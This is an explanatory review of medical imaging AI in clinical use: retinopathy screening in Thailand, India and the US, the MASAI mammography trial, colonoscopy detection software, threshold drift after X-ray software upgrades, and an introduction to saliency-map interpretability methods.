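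Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the country has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Meeting the target would mean screening 2.7 million people a year. If the specialists read all the retinal photographs themselves, each would have to screen 13,500 people a year, or 54 every working day, in addition to treating patients.

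Nurses photographed patients' eyes during diabetes check-ups and looked at the images first. Most told Beede and colleagues that they could recognise retinopathy but not judge its severity. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one said. An ophthalmologist, usually elsewhere, then decided whether the patient needed an examination.

The wait for an ophthalmologist's reply depended on the nurse's first impression of the photograph. If it looked normal, the nurse typically emailed it in a batch with several weeks of other photographs, and the ophthalmologist replied within one to two weeks. If it looked abnormal, some nurses sent it immediately by instant message and usually had an answer within days, sometimes within hours. A patient photographed at the start of a four-week batch would wait five or six weeks, and MIT Technology Review reports waits of up to ten weeks.

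The old routine was therefore slowest for patients the nurse thought were healthy. The model was supposed to return a result in less than ten minutes, which would help these patients most, especially any whose retinopathy the nurse had missed. Patients with obviously abnormal photographs had less to gain, at least in clinics where nurses used instant messages.

The nurses also wanted to improve their grading by comparing it with the model's, and some wanted evidence to show to doctors who dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. Both uses depended on the model returning a grade.

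### What happened to a rejected photograph

Before grading a photograph, the system checked its quality. Beede explains that some photographs had blurred or dark areas, and that the system might class these as ungradable because the flaws could hide anatomy needed for a definite result. MIT Technology Review reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

The share of patients affected can be higher than the share of images that fail. Suppose 20% of images fail and each patient needs one readable image of each eye. If the images of both eyes always fail together, 20% of patients are affected, but if they fail independently, 36% are.

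At first, the study's rules required every patient with an ungradable image to see an ophthalmologist. This meant going to another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses found these referrals frustrating, particularly when they had seen no disease in the rejected image themselves. Some spent time retaking the image or trying to edit it so that the system would accept it.

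Retaking a photograph is sensible if the cause was a blink or a narrow pupil that has since widened. Editing is riskier, because software can't restore a haemorrhage that the camera failed to capture in bad light. If the edited photograph passed the quality check, the network might wrongly clear the eye, whereas a failed check would have sent the patient to a specialist. Editing could therefore spare some patients an unnecessary journey but lead to a missed diagnosis for others. The published accounts mention the editing but not whether it ever led to such an error. Developers who test a model on stored photographs have no reason to think of this risk, because nobody in those tests is trying to get a picture past the check.

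Figures from Scotland give a rough idea of whether the nurses were right that these patients were healthy. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening images were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% still had ungradable images. At the same rates, 200 Thai patients with rejected photographs would include about 123 with no retinopathy, 20 with it, and 57 who still had no readable picture. The Thai proportions could be quite different, though, because the Scottish patients had only recently been diagnosed with diabetes, and those with ungradable images were 72 years old on average.

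A patient without retinopathy may still need the appointment. Cataract often makes photographs ungradable in poorer countries, according to *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam*, and a patient with a dense cataract should go to an eye clinic anyway. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, a study of an American screening programme, cites an estimate that half of patients with ungradable images have some significant eye disease. So the system could be right to refer a patient even if a nurse correctly saw no retinopathy in the photograph.

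During the study, Beede and colleagues stopped automatically referring patients with ungradable images. Instead, they had eye specialists review the images together with the patients' medical records. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. It also meant that specialists again did some of the reading that the model was meant to take over.

### Slow uploads and long journeys

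The system graded photographs on a remote server, so clinics had to upload them. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload and that the internet connection sometimes failed. Uploading one image of each eye would therefore take two to three minutes per patient. MIT Technology Review describes nurses who screened dozens of patients an hour. At two dozen an hour, a nurse has two and a half minutes for each patient, so the uploads alone could take up the whole appointment.

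One nurse described a worse morning, when patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic screened only ten of them in the first two hours, an average of 12 minutes each. At the reported speed, uploading over a steady connection would take at most three of those minutes. Outages and repeated photographs probably took much of the rest.

These delays come from the upload, not from the network's weights, so no accuracy test would detect them. Software that ran on a computer in the clinic would avoid the upload, as the seven products in the US veterans' study did when researchers ran them offline. The Thai patients valued the system mainly for its quick results, and a slow connection removed much of that benefit.

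Beede and colleagues also report that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study, for fear that it would cause them unnecessary hardship. Usage records can easily miss this form of abandonment, because the clinic still uses the system while staff steer some patients away from it. Steering patients away could also distort measured accuracy. If nurses were more likely to discourage patients who lived far away, and those patients had more advanced disease because they rarely saw a doctor, the study would contain too few of the cases that matter most. Nobody has shown that this happened in Thailand, but an analyst who had only the study's images would have no reason to look for it.

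### Rejected images and misread images

Many retellings describe the Thai study as evidence that the model was inaccurate in practice. Engadget writes that the model had 90% accuracy in the laboratory but "didn't perform as well in real life". The review *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* states that the system "performed poorly" and that persistent image-quality problems halted the study. *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* cites the study as a case of a tool reducing the quality of care.

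The study's findings don't support the first of these claims. Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed staff, and left the comparison of the model's grades with a reference standard to the accuracy study. They documented a quality check that rejected photographs before the network graded them. The claim that the study stopped early is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which screened 7,940 patients up to March 2020. Google didn't give up on the model either. Hagen reports in *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand* that the company later licensed it for use in both countries.

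It is harder to tell whether the quality of care fell. The model made care worse for patients who lost a day's wages over a rejected photograph of a healthy eye, but better for those who learned about serious retinopathy the same morning instead of six weeks later. To judge the overall effect, researchers would have to count both groups and compare them with patients under the old routine. The newsletter *From Proof of Concept to Production* makes a milder claim, that the technology "isn't working well in production yet", which fits the observations better.

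Misread images and rejected images need different remedies. A model that misreads photographs may need a new threshold or more training. If the quality check rejects too many, a clinic can try a darker room, a better camera or more practice for the staff, or the developers can make the check less strict. Rejections can also harm patients, because someone with retinopathy who gets no grade and never sees a specialist is no better off than someone the model wrongly cleared.

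### Why the system rejected so many photographs

Training on high-quality images is at best an incomplete explanation for the model's rejection of ordinary ones, because the 2016 model's training images came from a collection with many poor pictures. The explanation is common, and appears in *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a commentary on the Thai study, and in both news reports. The developers also decided how strict to make the quality check. A strict check makes the grades that the clinic receives more accurate, because the hardest photographs get no grade, but somebody else then has to examine more patients.

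Poor lighting, which for a fundus camera usually means too much room light, was another likely cause of the rejections. Beede found that lighting varied between clinics and could affect image quality, and *AI in the "Real World"* lists a lack of rooms suitable for good photographs among the obstacles. The study didn't measure how many rejections were due to light. That would have required photographing the same patients with the lights on and off, or at least recording the light level with every picture. Hurried staff, cataracts, eye movement and the camera itself can also spoil a photograph, and several of these may occur together. The number can't be worked out from the dark rooms in Punjab either, because other things changed along with the light.

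It is also unclear how many of these photographs a person would have rejected. In the American screening programme, individual readers classed between 3% and 27% of images as ungradable, and the retina specialist rejected fewer than the optometrist or the general ophthalmologist. The study cites a range of 4% to 35% from other work. The Thai system's rejection rate of just over a fifth is therefore within the human range, although a lenient specialist could well have graded many of the photographs it refused. Beede notes that clinicians' views of what is gradable vary with their experience and equipment, so any fixed standard will seem too strict to some.

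The review in Retinal Physician gives a different figure for Thailand, 8% to 39% of images rejected. It cites the accuracy study for this, not the observations by Beede and colleagues, and doesn't state whether the range covers different clinics, periods or something else. If it covers clinics, the highest rejection rate was almost five times the lowest with the same model, which would suggest that local conditions mattered a great deal. Without that detail, the range can't be used to check the figure of a fifth.

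### Who takes the photograph

A US comparison gives better evidence about one local condition, who operates the camera. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports on work that Madelyn Class, a medical student at Temple University in Philadelphia, presented at a conference in 2024. The university's health system had introduced AI screening for retinopathy at nine primary-care sites and two eye clinics.

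| | Primary care | Eye clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the photographs | Medical assistants | A photographer trained in eye imaging |
| Ungradable photographs | 42.5% | 14.5% |
| Patients diagnosed with more than mild retinopathy | 13% | 24% |
| Follow-up appointments | 58% | 80% |

Some of the photographs from primary care showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall instead of a retina. A strict quality check is useful for such pictures because a network without one would still give them a severity score. Corruption tests do not cover this kind of failure because they start from a picture of a retina.

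Every camera operator had received training on the device, so one session evidently wasn't enough. Class suggests that some operators were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested, and that clinics will have to keep monitoring each operator's photographs. Jennifer Lim, a retina specialist in Chicago who commented on the work, considers the problem "fixable" with such monitoring. Class also suggests robotic cameras, which would leave less to the operator, but the comparison tested neither monitoring nor robotic cameras.

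The two settings differed in their patients and rooms as well as their staff. Patients at an eye clinic may be more used to having their eyes photographed, and the rooms may be better suited to it. But eye clinics also tend to see people with worse eye disease, which should make photography harder. The comparison can't separate these influences, but differences between patients alone are unlikely to explain pictures of curtains.

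Bad photographs may partly explain the lower rate of diagnosis in primary care. If the percentages of ungradable photographs also apply to patients, and the diagnosis rates are shares of everyone screened, the 13% diagnosed in primary care would be about 23% of those with readable photographs. At the eye clinics, 24% would become about 28%. Most of the apparent difference in disease would disappear, much as it did between Seattle and Atlanta in the veterans' study. A manager who saw only the 13% and 24% figures might conclude that primary-care patients had little need of screening.

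The difference between the settings is larger when follow-up is included. If the reported follow-up rates also held for patients with ungradable photographs, about 18% of primary-care patients would get neither a reading nor an appointment, compared with 3% at the eye clinics. AI screening is supposed to help most in primary care, because primary care reaches people who don't see an eye doctor.

The primary-care figure is also about twice the share of images that the system rejected in Thailand. This suggests that the problem seen in Thailand isn't limited to poor countries, though it doesn't show that Thai nurses took better pictures than American medical assistants, because the cameras and software may have differed.

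### Separating the model from the screening programme

Some of the burdens in the Thai clinics might have arisen without any model. *Blind Spots in Telemedicine* reports on interviews and extensive observation at three clinics for low-income patients in California, where staff photographed the eyes of people with diabetes for remote screening. Patients got better access to screening, but the programme often gave new tasks and responsibilities to staff who already had few resources. A general clinic that takes on eye screening needs a room, a camera operator, time to take the photographs and a way to follow up referrals, whether a specialist or a model reads the images.

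The Thai nurses were already photographing eyes before the model arrived. The new system introduced immediate rejections, uploads during the appointment and automatic referrals. This before-and-after contrast is good evidence that the system caused the problems the nurses described, since they described each one as it happened. It is much weaker evidence of how large those problems were, because all 11 clinics received the system, leaving no comparison group, and they were too few to represent the whole country. A comparison with clinics that had the same crowded mornings but only a faster email service to the ophthalmologist might have shown how much the model itself helped or hindered.

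The same caution applies to the favourable observations. Beede reports that the system let nurses identify positive results immediately and confidently, which led to quicker referrals. She also told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Beede said patients cared less about whether a person or a machine read their pictures than about what the visit would be like. The nurse's example shows what is possible in a clinic where the system works well, but she may have been unusually productive before it arrived.

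Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, raise the same difficulty about the accuracy study, which also had slow internet and trouble with cameras and operators. They accept the study's evidence that the model read photographs well, but they call the model's other supposed advantages, such as better attendance at referrals and less work for human graders, "implied but unproven", and ask for a formal cost-benefit analysis. They also point out that faster screening does little for patients if the local health system has no specialist to treat them.

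## Prospective studies, randomised trials and audits of deployed systems

While Beede and colleagues were observing how Thai nurses dealt with photographs the model rejected, another team measured how well the same model graded the photographs it accepted. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers nine primary-care sites, where patients due for routine screening immediately received the model's result and referral advice. Regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure. A separate group of specialists supplied the reference standard, so the researchers could score the model and the regional specialists on the same patients.

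| Vision-threatening retinopathy | Model | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The model detected more of the patients whose sight was at risk than the specialists did, and a difference this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.024). It raised no more false alarms than they did. This is evidence that a model developed in the laboratory can accurately read photographs from ordinary clinics.

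The study has limits. The researchers excluded patients whose eyes staff couldn't photograph at all. The reference standard probably covered only a sample of the 7,651 patients analysed, because the confidence interval for sensitivity (87.1% to 95.0%) is about as wide as one would expect from 200 diseased patients, and the interval for specificity fits about 1,000 healthy ones. Google and a Bangkok hospital funded the study. The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for reasons including retinopathy, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so good accuracy didn't mean few referrals.

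### The first trial for an autonomous system

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested a different retinal product, IDx-DR, at ten primary-care practices in the United States. A pivotal trial is the main study a company submits to a regulator. Based on this trial, the FDA authorised IDx-DR as the first medical AI that could give a diagnosis without a clinician checking it.

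The team enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The camera operators were existing staff who had never photographed an eye and got four hours of training. They took two pictures of each eye and submitted them to the software, which checked their quality within seconds. If it rejected the pictures, the operator could try up to three times, then widen the patient's pupils with drops and try up to three times more. An outside contractor held the locked software and the results, so the company couldn't adjust anything during the trial.

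The reference standard was much more demanding than having a panel grade the same photographs. Certified photographers took stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a scan of its thickness, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them.

The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease. It caught all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy. After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The sensitivity estimate exceeded the 85% target, as Abràmoff and colleagues write, but its confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The trial formally ruled out only a sensitivity under 75%.

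An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the drop, and only some of them concern the model, so it may be only partly the failure that the theory predicts. The reference photographs covered a wider area, so they could show disease outside the software's images. Expert photographers also took them, so they were sharper than the photographs taken by practice staff. Finally, the trial took patients as they came, whereas laboratory datasets tend to contain a more convenient selection. The first reason would also have lowered the sensitivity of a perfect reader given the same images as the software. For comparison, the paper cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the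 same grading standard.

The trial also had very few ungradable patients. The software gave no result for 33 (3.9%) of the 852 patients with a complete reference grading, and 10 of those 33 had more than mild disease. If a clinic referred all 33, sensitivity would be 88.0% and specificity 86.3%, but if the clinic sent them all home, sensitivity would fall to 83.2%.

This is far from the 42.5% of photographs that were ungradable at the Philadelphia health system's primary-care sites, where medical assistants also took the photographs. The protocol probably explains part of the gap. Just over a third of the trial's patients needed at least one repeat, and 23.6% needed drops before the software gave a result. A practice using the same software without time for drops might leave about a quarter of its patients without a reading, a share similar to that in the Thai clinics.

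Another 40 patients lacked a complete reference grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that even if the software had been wrong about every one of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the 75% threshold.

The patients without usable results may have differed from the rest. Nearly half of them (35 of 73) had a cloudy lens or one that couldn't be graded, compared with about a tenth of the others. African Americans made up 46.6% of the patients without usable results and 28.2% of the rest. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but a simple test of those two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.001. The comparison was unplanned, and more than half of these patients were missing the reference grading rather than the software's result, so the difference is only a reason to examine race in later trials.

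IDx, which employed or had ties to some of the researchers, funded the trial. Later products have gone through similar trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by company staff, describes three prospective studies of a rival system with more than 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the maker of IDx-DR changed its software to work with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one lower-contrast picture per eye, and ran a new trial at eight practices. A new trial is expensive, but it avoids assuming that the software will be as accurate with one camera as with another.

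### What 47 prospective studies have in common

Good results in two studies could be due to luck or to companies publishing their successes. *Real-World Prospective Validation and Economic Evaluation of Deep Learning-based Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Ran, Ding and colleagues, 2025) pooled 47 studies found by searching five databases up to August 2025. The average AUROC was 0.974 for vision-threatening retinopathy, 0.965 for any retinopathy and 0.959 for referable retinopathy. These averages are slightly below the 0.991 that Gulshan and colleagues obtained in the laboratory, but they show that the typical model still distinguishes very well between arriving patients with and without the disease.

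For referable disease, measured performance differed significantly depending on whether staff dilated the patients' pupils and whether the study controlled image quality. It also varied with the region, clinical pathway, sample size, grading criteria, reference standard and network design. A high pooled AUROC therefore partly reflects how researchers ran their studies. A clinic can copy a study's quality control if it means retaking bad images, but not if it means excluding them from the analysis, because the clinic still has to assess those patients.

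These comparisons are between studies, and those that used drops probably differed from the rest in several other ways. The pooled AUROCs also don't measure whether each model's threshold suited the clinics that used it.

Accurate AI screening was also not always good value for money. Ran and colleagues reviewed 15 economic analyses and found that it was cost-effective in high-income countries. Results in middle-income countries were mixed and depended on start-up costs, how well patients controlled their blood sugar, and whether they followed advice. Hardly any studies covered the poorest countries.

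A randomised trial can measure whether a system gets more people screened, which an accuracy study does not. In the ACCESS trial, described in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. A model that misses one case in ten but examines every patient can find more disease than a specialist who misses none but sees only half the patients.

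### An audit of a system in daily use

Even a prospective study differs from routine work, because staff know they are being watched and the researchers have recently trained them. The audit by Brant and colleagues is valuable because it sampled photographs from ordinary work at 45 sites in southern India between January 2019 and July 2023. The sites included hospitals, diabetes clinics and small "vision centres", where technicians examine patients and an ophthalmologist reviews the case by video link. Staff used three makes of camera and took up to three pictures per eye, first without pupil-dilating drops, then with them if all the pictures were ungradable.

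Three US ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 graded each of the 4,537 photographs, one per patient. The 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe or proliferative disease apply to gradable photographs. The model undergraded four of the advanced cases as moderate, which was still enough for a referral. Brant and colleagues therefore report no clinically significant misses among the advanced cases. When they added macular oedema to the definition, 3.7% of cases went without a referral.

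These figures probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, for two reasons. The audit kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which would tend to remove the hardest ones. Many of its authors also worked for Google or Verily, which developed the system, or for Aravind, the hospital group that uses it. Still, the companies could have withheld the results, and the authors believe theirs is the first large report on how an approved eye-screening model performed after release.

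The rejected photographs also affect the accuracy claim. The published percentages are consistent with about 134 advanced cases among the photographs that both the model and the graders could read, but the graders found 146 in all, so about a dozen were probably in photographs that the model refused to grade. The Indian programme referred those patients anyway. A programme that sent them home would have missed those dozen cases, about 8% of the total, even with the same model and the same published sensitivity.

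The audit's tables also allow a rough estimate of the work that the system creates. The programme refers patients for moderate or worse retinopathy, macular oedema or an ungradable image. Leaving out macular oedema, the counts are these:

| | Model | Human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Ungradable | 947 | 596 |
| Moderate | 417 | 411 |
| Severe | 123 | 37 |
| Proliferative | 134 | 109 |
| Total flagged | 1,621 (35.7%) | 1,153 (25.4%) |

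The model thus flagged about 36% of the photographs, and 947 of the 1,621 flags (58%) were for poor image quality. It flagged 468 more photographs than the human graders would have, 351 of them because of the quality check. In this programme, then, photographs rejected for poor quality took up more of the specialists' time than those the model misread. Including photographs flagged only for macular oedema would add at most 232 flags, bringing the share flagged to no more than about 41%.

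This is an estimate for images, and the share of patients could be higher or lower. The audit included only one photograph from each person, but a problem in either eye leads to a referral, which would raise the share (to 59% if problems in the two eyes were independent, and to less if they tend to occur together). Retakes would lower it, because staff could follow a rejected photograph with a better one, but the sample doesn't show how often they did.

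Age was the strongest known risk factor for a rejected photograph. The model rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients. The rejection rate was slightly higher for men than for women (22.2% against 19.5%). Brant and colleagues suggest that the rate was higher in older patients because they have more cataracts and pupils that widen less, but they had no photographs of the front of the eye and state that they couldn't quantify the causes. The audit also can't show how much room light contributed.

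The paper also estimates that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease, by applying the 3.7% prevalence to 600,000 patients. That percentage comes only from gradable photographs, so the estimate assumes that advanced disease is as common among patients whose photographs nobody could read. Counting only the cases that graders saw, 146 in 4,537, would give about 19,300.

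### MASAI and breast screening

None of these studies shows whether using the model makes patients better off. To test that, researchers have to randomly assign people to care with or without the model. The largest such trial of medical imaging AI so far, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022.

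In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, a commercial model called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The model also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas, but a radiologist was always involved in deciding whether to call a woman back.

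*Augmentation or erosion* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the model and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later analysis, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the model and 5.0 without it, and reading work was 44% lower with the model.

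Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which are found between two screening rounds or within two years after the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports this rate.

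| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading increases interval cancers by more than 20%, and the results showed that it doesn't. The margin was small, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That range includes an increase, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction, but the press reported one of 12%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, for example, states that the model "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. That 12% is a difference of about 11 women (roughly 82 against 93).

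The increase in sensitivity is statistically firmer (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from a fall in interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With the model, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening, and some perhaps never. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts, which favours the model because overdiagnosis is a greater worry with the latter. The group with the model also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues present this comparison only as descriptive.

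Even interpreted cautiously, this is a success. Radiologists read much less and raised no more false alarms, and women were at least about as safe. The way the programme used the model may have helped. A human looked at every mammogram, so if a new scanner had raised the model's scores, the main drawback would have been more double reading.

The trial tested Transpara 1.7, which has since been updated. On Norwegian mammograms, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The two versions were about equal for interval cancers. The newer version looks better, but no randomised trial of this size has tested it, so a clinic that buys it is assuming that the benefit seen in the trial carried over.

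### Colonoscopy, where trial gains have been hard to repeat

In colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The standard measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

The trial evidence looks strong. Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials, and *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports that the software raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In trials where each patient had two colonoscopies in a row, the software reduced the share of adenomas missed the first time from 35.3% to 16.1%.

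The software's benefit has looked weaker in everyday use. Across eight non-randomised studies with 9,782 patients, doctors found adenomas in 44% of patients when they used the software and 38% when they didn't. The pooled ratio was 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.28. That interval includes both no effect and 1.21, the ratio in the randomised trials, so these studies don't confirm the benefit or rule it out. Patients also weren't assigned at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

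Two newer trials tried to combine random assignment with ordinary conditions. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* covers 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, some of them outside universities. The detection rate was 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026), Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues analysed 914 patients at five German practices. The detection rate there was 34.5% with the software and 32.9% without.

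The German result does not rule out a relative gain as large as the 21% in the pooled trials. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.5 percentage points worse to 7.7 points better, and a 21% gain would have meant about 6.9 points at these practices. The researchers had planned for a gain of 9 points and lost one centre with 200 patients. They calculate that confirming a difference as small as the one they saw would take more than 6,000 patients per group.

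Lux and colleagues focus on differences in doctors and patients to explain why the benefit might shrink, although poor images are another possibility. Most earlier trials took place in academic centres with motivated doctors, and in two European trials fewer than 40% of the patients had come for screening. Doctors who know they are being timed also withdraw the camera more slowly and find more adenomas, with or without software. The ten German doctors each had more than ten years of experience and may have had less to gain from the software. The four with the lowest detection rates improved by 5.9 points with the software and the others by 0.9, but with so few doctors this difference could easily be due to chance.

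Patel and colleagues, who reviewed the routine studies, offer two explanations in The Hospitalist's *Jury is still out on CADe*. Either doctors weren't making full use of the software or it has no effect. Software can't mark a polyp that the doctor never brings into view, and a correct box doesn't help if a tired doctor ignores it. In both cases the network could be performing as well as it did on its benchmark. Lux and colleagues had compared their system with two commercial ones beforehand and found similar performance.

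Even a real increase in adenoma detection may prevent less cancer than its size suggests. ACP Gastroenterology's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) reports a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which doctors using the software found more adenomas, but not more of the advanced growths that are closest to cancer. Similarly, in the German trial, adenomas under 6 mm made up 73.9% of those found with the software and 61.4% of those found without it.

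### When the mammography machine changes

The colonoscopy studies are mostly about how doctors use a model. The clearest example of a fixed model behaving differently because the images changed comes from breast screening.

Researchers ran a commercial model called Mia on 55,916 stored mammograms from a screening service in north-east Scotland. The manufacturer had trained Mia on images from several makes of machine, but nobody had evaluated it on images from the model of machine this service used. At the manufacturer's threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. The AUROC was 0.95, so Mia ranked the mammograms well, but the threshold was wrong for them.

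A second problem appeared after the manufacturer used local data to set a new threshold. Mia's recall rate held steady for a while, at 8% to 13% a month, then jumped to between 24% and 39%, on a different date for each machine. The image files showed that the jumps resulted from the service upgrading its X-ray processing software from version 1.7 to 1.8 on those dates. Mia itself hadn't changed, and the first human reader's recall rate, sensitivity and specificity all stayed about the same.

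The researchers needed one threshold for images from before the upgrade (0.27) and another for images from after it (0.43). With both thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women and found 91.4% of the cancers detected at screening, compared with 5.4% and 86.1% for the first reader. It would also have recalled 47 of the 138 women whose cancers were found only later. The images were stored ones, so no patient was affected. In live use without a second reader, routine maintenance that nobody had thought of as a change to the AI would have roughly tripled the service's recalls.

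Something similar happened in London with Google's mammography model. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested it on stored mammograms of 115,973 women from five English services. The model found 54.1% of the cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the team counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months. The model's specificity was slightly lower than the first reader's, at 94.3% against 95.2%.

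The team then ran the model on new patients at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023 to 2024, without letting its output influence their care. The team had set the model's thresholds using mammograms from about 2016. After about two weeks, they checked the recall rates and raised the thresholds.

| | Model | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
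| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AUROC was 0.98 in both the stored and the new mammograms, so the model ranked both sets equally well, but its threshold did not transfer to the new ones. Roschewitz and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they moved a network between scanners. The machines were probably part of the cause here too. The Scottish service used the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. In the stored images, the model recalled 10.9% of women screened on that machine and 6.3% of those screened on its predecessor. But the patients had also changed, and the human readers had become more selective. Kelly and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed.

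The London run included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to measure sensitivity well or to compare groups of women. Kelly and colleagues also saw large swings from week to week, which makes it hard to tell real drift from a temporary fluctuation.

Such changes can affect human readers too. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports on a 2025 study by William Lotter's team in which the X-ray machine's settings affected both the radiologists' performance and the AI's. The Scottish readers coped with their upgrade, perhaps because it changed the images in ways that matter little to a person.

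In both Scotland and London the change raised the scores. That kind of error is easy to notice because needless recalls take up appointments, and a manager who compares this month's recalls with last month's will see the increase. If an upgrade lowered the scores, recalls would fall and the clinic would seem to be running more smoothly, while the missed cancers would be found one by one over the next few years.

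## Whether explanation methods reveal what a model relies on

The Scottish researchers discovered that their breast-screening model depended on the X-ray processing software only after the model's recalls had jumped. Developers want to find such dependences before release. *Interpretability* methods aim to show which features of an image a model uses and how.

Older medical software hardly needed explanation methods. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives the example of the M1000 ImageChecker, a mammography system that the FDA approved in 1998. Its programmers wrote rules to find clusters of at least three bright spots and groups of lines radiating from one point, so they knew what it relied on. A deep-learning model has learned weights instead of written rules. Its early layers tend to detect edges and colours, and its later layers more complex shapes.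 But it may have millions of units, many of which don't correspond to anything a doctor would name.

### How a heat map is made

The most common explanation for an image model is a *saliency map*, a heat map of the regions said to have influenced the output most. The simplest version uses the gradient. For each pixel, the software calculates how fast the model's score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter:

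saliency of pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here S is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. If a toy model computes S = 0.5x₁ + 0.01x₂, the first pixel gets a value of 0.5 and the second gets 0.01, so the first appears brighter on the map.

The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. When a model is almost certain, changing any single pixel may barely affect the score, even in the region that made the model certain. *Integrated Gradients* reduces this problem. It starts from a blank image, gradually turns it into the photograph, and adds up the gradients along the way. *Expected Gradients* does the same from many real images instead of one blank one. *SmoothGrad* averages the maps of several noisy copies of the photograph, and *Guided Backprop* discards negative values as the calculation passes back through the network.

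*Grad-CAM* works near the end of the network, where the picture has become a coarse grid. In each cell p of the grid, the network has a set of numbers Aₖ(p) for how strongly it has detected various patterns. Grad-CAM multiplies each number by wₖ, the effect of that pattern on the score, adds up the results and drops negative totals:

heat at cell p = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(p))

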